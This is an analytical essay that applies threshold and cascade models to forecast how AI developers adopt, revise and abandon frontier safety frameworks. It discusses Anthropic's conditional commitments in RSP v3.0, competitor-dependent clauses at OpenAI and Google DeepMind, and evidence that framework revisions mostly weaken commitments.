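With twenty companies, an ambiguity of 0.2 gave an 80 percent chance of full adoption once one company had started. With twelve, the outcome is hard to predict when ambiguity is between about 0.2 and 0.3. If the estimate for frameworks is right, someone who saw Anthropic publish the first one could reasonably have put the chance of wide adoption between 71 and 93 percent. Wide adoption did follow, but requests from governments could have produced it without any bandwagon.

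Adoption can be high even when ambiguity is low. A company that can test a filter will adopt it if the results are good and it can afford the cost, whatever its rivals do. In that case, a forecaster should look at test results and costs instead of counting adopters. The 5 percent in the table applies to a standard that most companies expect to lose money on, and fewer companies may expect to lose money on containment after the summer of 2026.

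If developers treat a rival's refusal as a judgement on the standard, an informational cascade is possible, and its outcome depends on how accurate their private assessments are. The three clean years were about as informative as an assessment that is right 55 percent of the time. If companies' assessments were no better than that, a good standard would be adopted only 57 percent of the time. Most refusals are silent and carry little information, but Meta refused the European code publicly.

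### A dozen unequal companies that keep deciding

The developers don't carry equal weight. Suppose each of the four leading ones has a weight of 2 and each of the other eight has a weight of 0.5, which keeps the average at 1. At an ambiguity of 0.2, a company that expects to lose 1 needs to see adopters with a total weight above 5. Three leaders are enough, with a total of 6, but all eight smaller companies total only 4. A forecaster who knows what the leaders intend can therefore ignore much of the sector. The drawback is that one leader changing its mind has the same effect as four smaller companies changing theirs.

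A stalled standard is more likely to start spreading again if companies reconsider it often. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in about three years, which suggests roughly three decisions a year rather than the one assumed earlier. Under Macy and Evtushenko's formula, a company 20 percentage points short of its threshold has a 15 percent chance of adopting by accident at least once in nine decisions. If six companies are in that position, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one of them does. An accidental adoption can restart the spread only if the company keeps the standard long enough for others to respond, and a company that reconsiders three times a year also has three chances a year to drop it.

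Governments can override the process by making a standard compulsory. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on requiring published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the better-known ones in California, New York and Illinois. It also notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Forecasting adoption therefore partly means forecasting what legislatures and courts will do. This is easier in one respect, because a bill's text and recorded votes are public, while a board's threshold for adopting a standard is usually secret.

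### Reasons to distrust any forecast

The small number of developers is the best reason to expect that the unpredictability in the models will carry over to AI. In a sector with thousands of companies, accidents and eccentric decisions partly cancel out. With only twelve, a new chief executive at one could open or close a gap in the thresholds. Even when Andreoni and his co-authors set the payoffs in their experiment, only half of the ten-person groups tipped.

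Better evidence will not arrive in time to help forecasters. A company that adopts rules against catastrophe because its rivals did will not learn within any useful period whether it was right, so a mistaken cascade could last for decades. The bell curve also implies a 32 percent chance that none of the twelve companies expects to gain from a given standard. At an ambiguity of 0.5, this chance accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty about adoption, because the other companies usually follow once one has moved. When evidence is weak, the outcome therefore depends on whether at least one company is willing to go first, which a survey of average opinion would not reveal.

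Public shocks make forecasts even less reliable because they affect every developer. If a forecaster's errors about twelve companies were independent, they would tend to average out. But an incident or an election shifts all twelve companies at once, and nobody can predict when the next incident will happen.

The spread of frameworks is a weak counterexample, because publishing a document takes little effort. A forecaster who correctly predicted the number of documents has not yet been tested on the parts of a standard that are harder to adopt.

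### Reasons to think the sector is more predictable than the models

The models' outcomes are hard to predict largely because nobody can see the thresholds, but a dozen companies are few enough to study individually. Their leaders give interviews, their lobbyists comment on bills, and many of their promises have public deadlines. In May 2024, a forecaster could have predicted that most of the Seoul signatories would publish a framework and that many would do so close to the Paris summit. Both predictions would have been right, and the forecaster could have made them from the public deadline alone, without a threshold model.

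Leading developers also talk to one another through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whereas volunteers in the experiments that were hardest to forecast could not discuss their plans. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) calls frameworks "essential" for developers that want to manage severe risks responsibly. Once an industry association takes that position, a large member without a framework would have to explain why it lacks one, and the evidence on effectiveness matters less to its decision about whether to adopt one.

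Laws such as SB 53 also keep the number of adopters from falling back to one or two, however weak the evidence is. High ambiguity makes such a fall less likely too.

These arguments for predictability are stronger for published frameworks at large American developers, because the law, public promises and industry habits all favor keeping them. A forecaster in December 2026 can be fairly confident that those companies will still have frameworks in two years. The case for unpredictability is stronger for the costly rules inside the frameworks, because their benefits are hardest to test and the law lets companies write their own terms. The forecaster has very little basis for predicting how many of the companies would hold back a profitable model because their framework required it.

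## How far early movers can be identified in advance

Someone who wants a safety standard to spread might look for the company that will adopt it first, the company whose adoption will influence others most, or the group whose adoption would lead the rest of the sector to follow. These can all be different. Suppose a small start-up will adopt the standard regardless, but its competitors ignore it. The market leader, which everyone watches, will adopt only after five others have. Two mid-sized companies would each adopt after seeing one rival do so, and seven more would adopt once those two had. The start-up will be first and the leader has the most influence, but no one will follow the start-up. Persuading either mid-sized company to adopt would bring in the other, then the seven, and finally the leader.

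A forecaster has to understand one company's reasons to predict who goes first. Predicting that company's influence also requires knowing who watches it and what they conclude from its choices. Predicting which group would tip the sector requires knowing nearly every company's threshold.

### Who watches whom

Granovetter's rioters could mostly see the whole crowd, but many companies watch only a few customers and direct rivals. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) describes a network in which each member sees only its neighbours' choices and adopts once a certain fraction of them have adopted.

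Watts's main illustration sets the adoption threshold at 18 percent for everyone. A company with five neighbours then adopts after one of them (20 percent) does, but a company with six needs two, because one in six is only 17 percent. Watts calls a member vulnerable if a single adopting neighbour can make it adopt. *Local cascades induced global contagion* notes that vulnerable members are not first movers, which need no adopting neighbour.

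One adoption can set off a very large cascade only if the vulnerable members form a connected cluster that runs through the network. Let p(k) be the share of members with k neighbours, v(k) the chance that such a member is vulnerable, and z the average number of neighbours. Watts's condition is

Σ k(k − 1) × v(k) × p(k) > z

Dividing the left side by z gives the average number of new neighbours that each link from an adopter brings within reach, counting zero when the link leads to a member that is not vulnerable. If this average is below 1, the cascade dies out, as an epidemic does when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average.

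With links placed at random and a threshold fraction of 18 percent, the condition holds when members have between about one and six neighbours on average. With fewer links, the network is too disconnected for adoption to spread far, and with more, one adopting neighbour is seldom enough to make a member adopt. Near the upper limit, Watts started 1,000 cascades and only one became very large, spreading through the whole network. Nothing about its starting point would have distinguished it beforehand from the other 999.

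The frontier developers are few and probably all watch one another, so their network is as dense as possible. Suppose there are twelve companies and each waits for 18 percent of the other eleven to adopt. One adopter (9 percent) is then too few to persuade any other company, but two (just over 18 percent) are enough to persuade all the rest. A search for the single most influential company would therefore fail, although any two companies could start the cascade. Watts's exact limits don't apply to a group this small, because he assumed a large network in which each member sees only a tiny part. They are a better guide to the thousands of organisations that might seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001.

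### Prominent leaders and easily influenced followers

A well-connected company has more chances to reach the vulnerable cluster. If the cluster covers a share S of the network, Watts puts the chance that a first adopter with k neighbours sets off a large cascade at 1 − (1 − S)^k. When S is 5 percent, the chance is 14 percent with three neighbours and 46 percent with twelve. But if influence runs both ways, a well-connected company is also harder to persuade, because each adopter is a smaller share of its neighbours.

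Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, tested the common marketing belief that a few influential people decide what spreads. They simulated populations of 10,000 and defined influential people as the 10% who directly influenced the most others. When the average person influenced three others, these people influenced about six, but the cascades they started were barely larger than average.

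Influential people mattered more near the edges of the range in which cascades are possible. Watts and Dodds also tried much more unequal networks, in which one person might directly influence 119 others. At the sparse edge of the range, influential people in these networks started cascades more than ten times the average size, although they directly influenced only about six times as many people. But cascades were less successful overall, because the people who were easiest to persuade had too few links to pass the idea on.

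Influential people are hard to persuade in the threshold model, which might have biased the test against them. Watts and Dodds therefore tried a contagion model in which each contact has its own chance of success, so well-connected people are easier to persuade. Influential people started larger cascades than others did, but the increase was still less than proportional to their influence.

Watts and Dodds concluded that large cascades usually depend on a critical mass of easily influenced people who influence one another. They compared this with a forest fire, whose size depends much more on wind and dry fuel than on the spark. The person who starts a large cascade may just have been in the right place, though observers tend to credit them with special powers afterward.

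This conclusion applies only partly to AI developers, because Watts and Dodds studied informal influence between ordinary people and excluded public figures and heads of organisations. OpenAI's decisions are more like a public figure's, since every other developer hears of them at once. Even so, a leader needs followers who are ready to move, which is why the prize for early switchers in Andreoni's experiment often failed. Someone choosing a first mover therefore also needs to consider which company would move second.

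### Copying the successful

Companies may care less about how many rivals have adopted something than about how well those rivals are doing. In *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades*, Almirall, Willmott and Cortés (2026) compared these two influences in a simulation of 1,000 firms, each linked to about four others, that could switch to a digital technology. Digital firms grew ten times as fast on average, though less reliably. A firm switched when enough of its neighbours were digital, counting all neighbours in one version and only those worth more than itself in the other.

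Almirall and his co-authors counted a run as a cascade only if adoption rose quickly and reached at least half of the firms. When firms copied the majority, adoption typically ended at 1.2 percent, and no run produced a cascade. When they copied successful firms, adoption typically ended at 90 percent, and 99 percent of runs produced a cascade.

The settings explain much of this contrast. The average threshold was 70 percent, so a typical firm that counted all four of its neighbours needed at least three of them to be digital. That is rare when only 1 percent of firms start out digital. If a firm counted only neighbours more valuable than itself and had just one, it needed only that one to be digital.

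Almirall and his co-authors then varied the first adopters' positions, which included hubs (firms with many links) and bridges (firms that lie on many of the shortest routes between others).

| Position of the first adopters | Runs with a cascade, network with similar numbers of links | Runs with a cascade, network dominated by hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Together in one cluster | 16% | 63% |
| Random | 47% | 33% |
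| Bridges | 88% | 100% |
| Hubs | 86% | 100% |

The position of the low-threshold firms mattered even more. When these firms were on hubs and bridges, essentially every run produced a cascade, even with the first adopters scattered at random. Cascades occurred in 92 percent of runs when the first adopters were well placed but the low-threshold firms were placed at random, and in 51 percent when both were placed at random. This agrees with Watts and Dodds about the importance of people who are ready to follow.

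These differences are large partly because Almirall and colleagues chose settings at the tipping point, where small changes have the greatest effect. In one test near that point, raising the share of first adopters from 0.3 to 1 percent increased the chance of a cascade from 15 to 93 percent without any special placement. Someone who can recruit a few more companies as first adopters may therefore not need to know which companies watch which others.

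The mechanism also failed under conditions that resemble those for safety standards. Cascades disappeared when digital firms grew only twice as fast as other firms. In the sparse network, they also disappeared when a firm had to see at least two successful adopters before adopting. Under the same rule, cascades occurred in 53 to 68 percent of runs when each firm had about fifty neighbours and there were more first adopters.

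An effective safety standard prevents accidents, but this does little for a company's visible growth. Other companies could still copy a thriving adopter if they wrongly credited the standard for success that came from a better product. A forecaster who expects this would have to predict both which companies will adopt the standard and which of those will prosper.

### What a small adopter can reveal

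A small company's adoption can be better evidence that a standard is worth adopting than a large company's, even though large companies attract more attention and, in the bandwagon model, well-regarded adopters exert more pressure. Much of the cost of an ISO 9000 certificate is fixed, so certification is worth more to a large facility than to a small one. A mid-sized company that sees a smaller rival get certified can therefore infer that certification would probably pay for itself too, but it learns little from the certification of a much larger company.

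Terlaak and King tested this argument on 13,710 American manufacturing facilities between 1988 and 2000, 23 percent of which became certified. If a smaller facility had been among the first in its industry to become certified, the yearly chance that an otherwise average facility would follow rose from 0.23 to 0.45 percent. Early certification by a larger facility also raised the chance, but by significantly less.

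If information was the reason, smaller adopters should have had less effect on facilities that could learn about certification in other ways. Terlaak and King found a weaker effect on facilities that belonged to large corporations and, less consistently, on facilities with certified neighbours in their own industry. These results can't prove what managers were thinking, but a simple preference for copying small firms would not explain them.

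Terlaak and King expect small adopters to have this advantage only when adoption is visible and companies believe larger companies gain more from it. ISO 9000 met both conditions, because public registers listed every certified facility and managers complained about the cost to small firms. ISO's name also gave the standard credibility from the start, so it relied less on a famous adopter.

Frontier safety frameworks meet these conditions only in part. They are public, and the cost of writing one is mostly fixed, so when the start-up Magic published its framework, Meta and Amazon could infer that they could afford one too. The long lull in adoption that followed suggests this information made little difference. A framework also does little to restrict a company whose models are far from having the dangerous abilities it describes. Magic's adoption therefore revealed something about the cost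 of writing a framework, but little about how much a leading developer would lose by holding back a model.

### What it takes to rule out a cascade

Harris and Topaz (2026), in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, worked out exactly when a few first movers will have no followers. Their subject is harmful conduct spreading through an institution, but the mathematics is the same for a good practice. Each company i has a threshold θ(i), the total pressure from others that it needs before it acts. Each other company puts some amount of pressure on it by acting. For any number k of first movers, add up the k largest of these amounts. No group of k or fewer companies can bring in anyone else if and only if

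sum of the k largest influences on company i < θ(i), for every company i

The theorem assumes that no company would act without pressure from others and that no company reverses its decision after acting. It holds because if the k most influential companies cannot move company i, no other group of k companies can.

In the unequal sector from the previous section, three leaders with a weight of 2 each could get a company to adopt the standard if it needed a total weight of more than 5. If every company there needs that much, no pair can start a cascade, because the two largest influences on any company add up to only 4. If even one company needs a total weight of only 3, two leaders are enough to get it to adopt, so a pair might be able to start a cascade.

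In general, the test requires every company's threshold and every company's influence on every other, which for twelve companies means 12 thresholds and 132 influences. A forecaster can manage with less by using cautious limits, for example by showing that a company's threshold is at least 5 and that no two rivals could exert a pressure of more than 4 on it, but this has to be done for all twelve. Showing that a particular pair would gain a follower is much easier, because it takes only one other company's threshold and the pair's influence on it.

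Harris and Topaz count even one further adopter as a cascade. In a sector that passes their test, a standard therefore cannot spread beyond its first adopters, but in a sector that fails, it may gain only one more. To find the groups that would tip the whole sector, a forecaster must trace the cascade from each possible starting group.

*Influence Maximization for Fixed Heterogeneous Thresholds* describes the search for the members who could change large parts of a network as computationally hard. This is a serious problem in large networks, but twelve companies form only 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, which a computer could check almost instantly. The difficulty with AI developers is getting the 144 numbers needed for the check.

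### Why companies' own answers are unreliable

A forecaster who asks each company how many others must adopt a standard before it will can get misleading answers. The economist Timur Kuran explained why in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), which presents a theory of revolutions. He argued that people who dislike their government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, so neither side knows how many would join an uprising. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini privately expected him to survive.

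In Kuran's model, a person weighs the reputation to be gained from each side against the discomfort of misrepresenting their own views. A simplified version for companies shows what this does to forecasts. Suppose a company gains 100 units of reputation multiplied by the share of rivals that have made the same choice. Two companies both privately favour a standard. One values acting on its opinion at 60, and the other at 20. The first adopts when

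100S + 60 ≥ 100(1 − S)

where S is the share that has adopted. That gives a threshold of 20 percent, and the same calculation for the other company gives 40 percent. While nobody has adopted, both stay silent and look like opponents. A secret ballot would show that both are in favour, but it would not show that one is twice as hard to move as the other.

Kuran similarly argues that a rise in discontent need not start a revolution, because even if many people privately want a new government, none may be willing to go first. Once a revolution has happened, people stop hiding their grievances, and it looks as though anyone could have seen it coming. The theory needed considerable elaboration in *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) to make it precise enough to simulate, which suggests that it is far from being a forecasting tool.

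Companies can overstate or understate how many others must act before they will. One that would follow a single rival might say that it needs the whole industry, in the hope that others will go first or that a regulator will offer better terms. Once safety pledges have become respectable, a reluctant company has a reason to sound willing. Several companies signed the Seoul commitments and then failed to publish a safety framework on time. A published condition for acting is firmer evidence than an interview, because outsiders can later check whether the company kept to it.

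### What a forecaster could have seen in August 2023

The spread of frontier safety frameworks allows a rough test of whether public information can identify early movers. The table lists some of the public information available about twelve developers at the end of August 2023, just before Anthropic published the first framework, and what each developer did later.

| Developer | Founding purpose or main business | Main customers | White House pledge | Exposure to regulators | What it did later |
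|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI safety research | Businesses | Yes | Low | First framework |
| OpenAI | Non-profit meant to make advanced AI benefit everyone | Public and businesses | Yes | Temporary ban on ChatGPT in Italy | Second framework |
| Google DeepMind | AI research, within a search company | Public and advertisers | Yes | Large EU competition fines | Third framework |
| Microsoft | Software | Businesses | Yes | Competition cases | Framework in 2025 |
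| Amazon | Retail and cloud computing | Public and businesses | Yes | Competition and consumer cases | Framework in 2025 |
| Meta | Social media | Advertisers | Yes | Record EU privacy fine | Framework in 2025, refused the EU code |
| Inflection AI | Personal chatbot | Public | Yes | Low | No framework |
| xAI | To understand the universe | None yet | No | Low | Draft in 2025, signed one chapter of the EU code |
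| Mistral | Openly released models | None yet | No | Based in the EU | No published framework, signed the EU code |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu | Online retail; AI research; university research | Varied | No | New Chinese rules on generative AI | No frameworks |

Founding purpose is the best predictor of which companies moved first. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic to focus on safety, OpenAI's charter promised to put safety before competition, and DeepMind's founders had long talked about the dangers of advanced AI. These were the first three companies to publish safety frameworks, in that order. The predictor is imperfect, though. Elon Musk had also warned about AI for years and signed a public call for a pause in March 2023, but his company xAI did not publish a draft framework until February 2025.

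A company's ties to METR, which proposed such frameworks, would have been a more specific clue. By March 2023, METR (then called ARC Evals) had already tested early versions of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that later published the first two frameworks. This fits the network models, since a company that already works with the people behind a standard hears of it early and finds it easier to adopt.

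Model capability could also explain both clues. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had some of the most capable models in 2023, so they had the most reason to prepare for dangerous abilities and were the obvious companies for METR to test. One sequence of adoptions isn't enough to separate the effects of a company's purpose, its connections and the capability of its models.

Most companies that pledged early went on to publish a framework, but so did several that had not. Of the seven companies that had made the White House commitments by August 2023, all but Inflection AI published one. A forecaster relying on those pledges would still have missed six of the twelve companies with frameworks by the end of March 2025: Naver, Magic, Cohere, G42, xAI and Nvidia.

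Knowing who a developer's customers were would have been little help in predicting when it would publish a safety framework. A forecaster who expected developers that sell to businesses to go first would have been right about Anthropic. But OpenAI, with its huge public following, published more than a year before Microsoft, which published in the same month as consumer-focused Meta.

Refusals were harder to predict. Neither Meta's history with European regulators nor its release of model weights was enough to distinguish it from companies that signed the European code. Meta received a record fine in May 2023 and kept its new app Threads out of the EU that July, but Google had also paid large European fines, and it signed. Mistral released its models' weights, as Meta did, and it signed too. Only the combination of the two characteristics singles out Meta, and with enough characteristics a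 forecaster can find a combination that singles out any company afterwards. Four yes-or-no characteristics already give 16 possible profiles, more than the number of companies here, which is twelve.

Since Meta later helped create the White House accord, a list of likely refusers would also have to be different for every standard.

### How much one sector can prove

This test is too easy to pass if the rules are selected after the result is known. If ten unrelated rules each picked one of the twelve companies at random, there would be a 58 percent chance that at least one picked Anthropic. The rules in this test are more sensible than that, but they were still selected afterwards.

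There are also very few independent decisions. Only Anthropic published a framework before any government had asked for one. For the other companies, the test largely measures which ones respond to governments.

It shows even less about influence, because official requests brought in so many companies at once that nobody saw what Anthropic and OpenAI would have set off by themselves. Their adoption might eventually have led the rest of the sector to follow, or no other company might have joined them.

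A fairer test would use a forecast recorded in advance. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already plan to found the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, so naming them would not test a forecaster's ability to identify early movers. A forecaster could record now which company will join fourth, which companies will join because it did, and which will stay out, with reasons for each prediction. Comparing such forecasts with the outcomes for several standards would show whether the same clues keep predicting which companies join.

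## Conditional promises, weakened commitments and the reversal of adoption

Some AI developers have published the conditions under which they would tighten or relax their safety rules in response to rivals. A promise that holds only if other companies do the same is called a conditional commitment, and it is the closest a company comes to putting its adoption threshold in writing. A company that keeps a safeguard only while enough rivals keep theirs may drop it when one of them does, so adoption can reverse in much the same way that it spreads.

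### Anthropic's three conditions

The most explicit conditions are in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. An appendix lists three situations in which Anthropic's obligations depend on its competitors. A "highly capable" model here is roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

| What Anthropic has strong evidence of | What it promises | Will it delay its own models? |
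|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one | To make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while its lead lasts |
| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

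Anthropic's threshold for copying an improvement that takes few resources is therefore one competitor. For a safeguard that takes many resources, the threshold is that all of its relevant competitors adopt it, unless Anthropic has a clear lead, in which case it promises to act alone.

Waiting for everyone can prevent adoption if other companies do it too. Suppose four developers have highly capable models and each promises strong safeguards once the other three have them. If all four start without the safeguards, they can keep their promises without ever adopting any. Macy and Evtushenko's group, in which everyone waits for one other person, is stuck for the same reason.

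Anthropic also has to know what its competitors are doing. It warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies and will have to use its best judgement.

### A change of starting point

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied it would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. Version 3.0 has no such commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation.

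Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. The company must now also publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months and maintain a public list of safety goals, although the goals are not binding.

The old commitment was always conditional. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened this exception to cover a competitor that had reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards while urging the US government to act.

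Williams and Freund point out that the new policy reverses Anthropic's default. The company used to commit to strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors did not have similar ones. It now commits to weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Whether companies start with a safeguard can decide whether they end up with it, even if nobody's threshold changes. Suppose two companies are each willing to pay for a safeguard only if the other does. If both start with it and may drop it only once the other has, both keep it, whereas if both start without it and promise to add it once the other has, neither does. This difference disappears if a third company has already refused the safeguard and both care about that, because the escape clause would then let them drop it.

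### The arguments over the change

Anthropic mainly argues that the risk to society depends on every developer. If one pauses while the others continue, it says, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had earlier helped METR develop the idea of such policies, gives further reasons, speaking for himself, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He argues that the old version distorted Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had reached the next level of danger could have forced a damaging pause, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that it had not. But he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

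Karnofsky also describes a grey zone in which a company can no longer show that a model is safe but cannot convince anyone else that it is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections because it could not make a good enough case that the risk of weapons misuse was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that if a company paused in this position, other people would mostly see it as raising a false alarm.

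Williams and Freund give more weight to the signal, arguing that a pause would have shown that Anthropic took the risks seriously and could have led others to act. Both views are plausible. A pause is so expensive that it would convince rivals Anthropic was sincere, without showing them that it was right. When the evidence is this weak, sincerity may not be enough to persuade a company that has made its own assessment.

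The two sides also disagree about what competitors would do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player is tempted to cheat, but both do better if both cooperate. Karnofsky rejects this comparison because he believes that some companies close behind the leaders would see any pause as an opportunity and would not pause in return. If he is right, no pause by other companies would meet their threshold for joining.

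Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use its decision as an excuse to weaken their promises. They would have liked a larger number of unconditional commitments that cost little, such as a minimum level of safety staffing. But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to one Anthropic would not follow.

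The change may have made all such promises less useful, because a promise brings a competitor closer to its threshold only if the competitor believes it. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now regard developers' safety commitments as worthless.

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. By July, in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it had promised to "strongly consider" pausing even in cases that the three conditions do not cover. A competitor still cannot rely on Anthropic to pause in those cases, because it has promised only to consider doing so.

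### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow themselves

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might lower its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the change publicly and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties, but said the framework containing this clause was still the foundation of its approach.

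OpenAI's clause allows it to weaken its rules if even one competitor lacks comparable safeguards. In a sector of twelve developers, its promise is therefore certain to hold only while all eleven others have such safeguards. But the clause does not require OpenAI to weaken its rules, so its actual threshold for doing so could be much higher than one competitor.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, allows the company to justify releasing a model by arguing that it adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* records that the previous version had no such provision. Google DeepMind also states that its framework will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Meta's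 threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so Meta's model could fall below the threshold if a competitor had an equally dangerous one.

Standards that depend on what competitors do can loosen without anyone breaking them. Suppose every developer may release a model up to 10 percent riskier than the riskiest one already available. After twelve releases at that limit, the riskiest model is 3.1 times as risky as the riskiest one at the start. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its competitor guards against this loosening.

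### What companies change when they revise

Anthropic's rewrite was one of many revisions. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tracked 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, who had to act, how firm the obligation was or what would trigger it. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to a less prominent or non-binding place.

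That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If all of them count as strengthening changes, the share of changes that weaken a framework falls to 48 percent. But a new commitment may require very little, so neither percentage shows whether a framework became weaker overall.

Developers were also more open about strengthening their commitments than about weakening them. Their published accounts of revisions did not specifically identify 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds had described AI speeding up research to, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate. The revised version mentioned only a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", but the announcement described the company's capability levels as sharper. Anthropic published marked-up copies for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0.

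A language model from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the documents independently. On a sample of fifty commitments, two other Claude models put the share of weakening changes at 78 and 77 percent, against 85 percent under Zhu's final codes. The direction of the result therefore seems more reliable than its size. All of the AI coders were made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study, but Zhu has published the data so that others can check them.

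Zhu's figures also help test whether other developers followed Anthropic in weakening their rules. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI all revised their frameworks in 2026. About 60 percent of their changes to existing commitments weakened those commitments, compared with 78 percent in developers' revisions before 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta strengthened more commitments than they weakened, and Meta added 57 new ones.

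These numbers show no rush to abandon commitments, but they are a weak test. Some of the revisions may have been under way before Anthropic published its own. The count also gives a dropped promise to pause the same weight as a small change in reporting.

### How much the frameworks require, and how much companies do

A safety framework may contain little even if it is never weakened. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 percent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent. The scores predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. SaferAI, the organisation behind the assessment, had helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24 percent.

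The assessors gave low marks for words such as "may" and "as appropriate", because a promise worded that way is hard to break. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" show them fuller versions of its publications. It had also removed the specific capability thresholds in its draft. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded those thresholds in tests of hacking ability.

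The scores are based on documents, so a company with good private habits but a vague framework would score badly. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of what companies had done. They divided the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each signatory's public disclosures up to the end of 2024. The sixteen companies averaged 53 percent, ranging from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI.

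The average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. This may be partly because companies have good reason to keep their defences secret and because some signatories hardly develop models at all. As with Responsible Care, membership was a poor guide to what members could show they had done. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, which suggests that early movers are more thorough, but they were mostly the largest developers, with the most staff to write reports.

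Even two companies that keep every promise may be following different standards. Anterola and colleagues compared the levels of hacking ability at which three developers' frameworks call for extra safeguards:

| Developer | What triggers extra safeguards |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" level | A model that removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets |
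| OpenAI, "Critical" level | A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets |
| Google DeepMind | A model that gives attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Nothing specific to hacking |

A model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's level, because OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on the harm that would follow. This complicates conditional commitments, because a company cannot easily tell whether a rival has "comparable" safeguards if the two frameworks require them at different points.

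Anterola and colleagues propose a common unit, the number of attacks a year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the harm each success does. If there are 1,000 attacks a year, 2 percent succeed and each success costs $1 million, the total is $20 million. If a publicly available model raises the number of attacks to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 percent, the total becomes $45 million, so the model adds $25 million. If restricting access cut the model's effect to 40 percent of that, the model would add $10 million. Regulators could then set one limit for everybody. The method needs reliable inputs, but Anterola and colleagues describe their own figures for hacking as illustrative and the evidence on biological weapons as too thin to set a limit.

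### How adoption runs backwards

Suppose all twelve companies in a sector have adopted a safeguard. Two will keep it whatever happens. Each of the other ten will keep it only while some minimum number of other companies do, and these minimums are 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11 and 11. Each company sees eleven others using the safeguard, so all the conditions are met. Then one of the two unconditional adopters gets a new owner, who drops the safeguard.

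| Companies remaining | Others that each one sees | Companies that leave next |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 | The one with the new owner |
| 11 | 10 | The two that need 11 |
| 9 | 8 | The three that need 9, 10 and 10 |
| 6 | 5 | The three that need 6, 7 and 8 |
| 3 | 2 | The two that need 3 and 5 |
| 1 | 0 | None |

One departure reduced the safeguard from complete support to a single adopter. It takes more than one company's return to restore that support. If the new owner readopts the safeguard, there are two adopters, but the next company needs three, so adoption stays at two.

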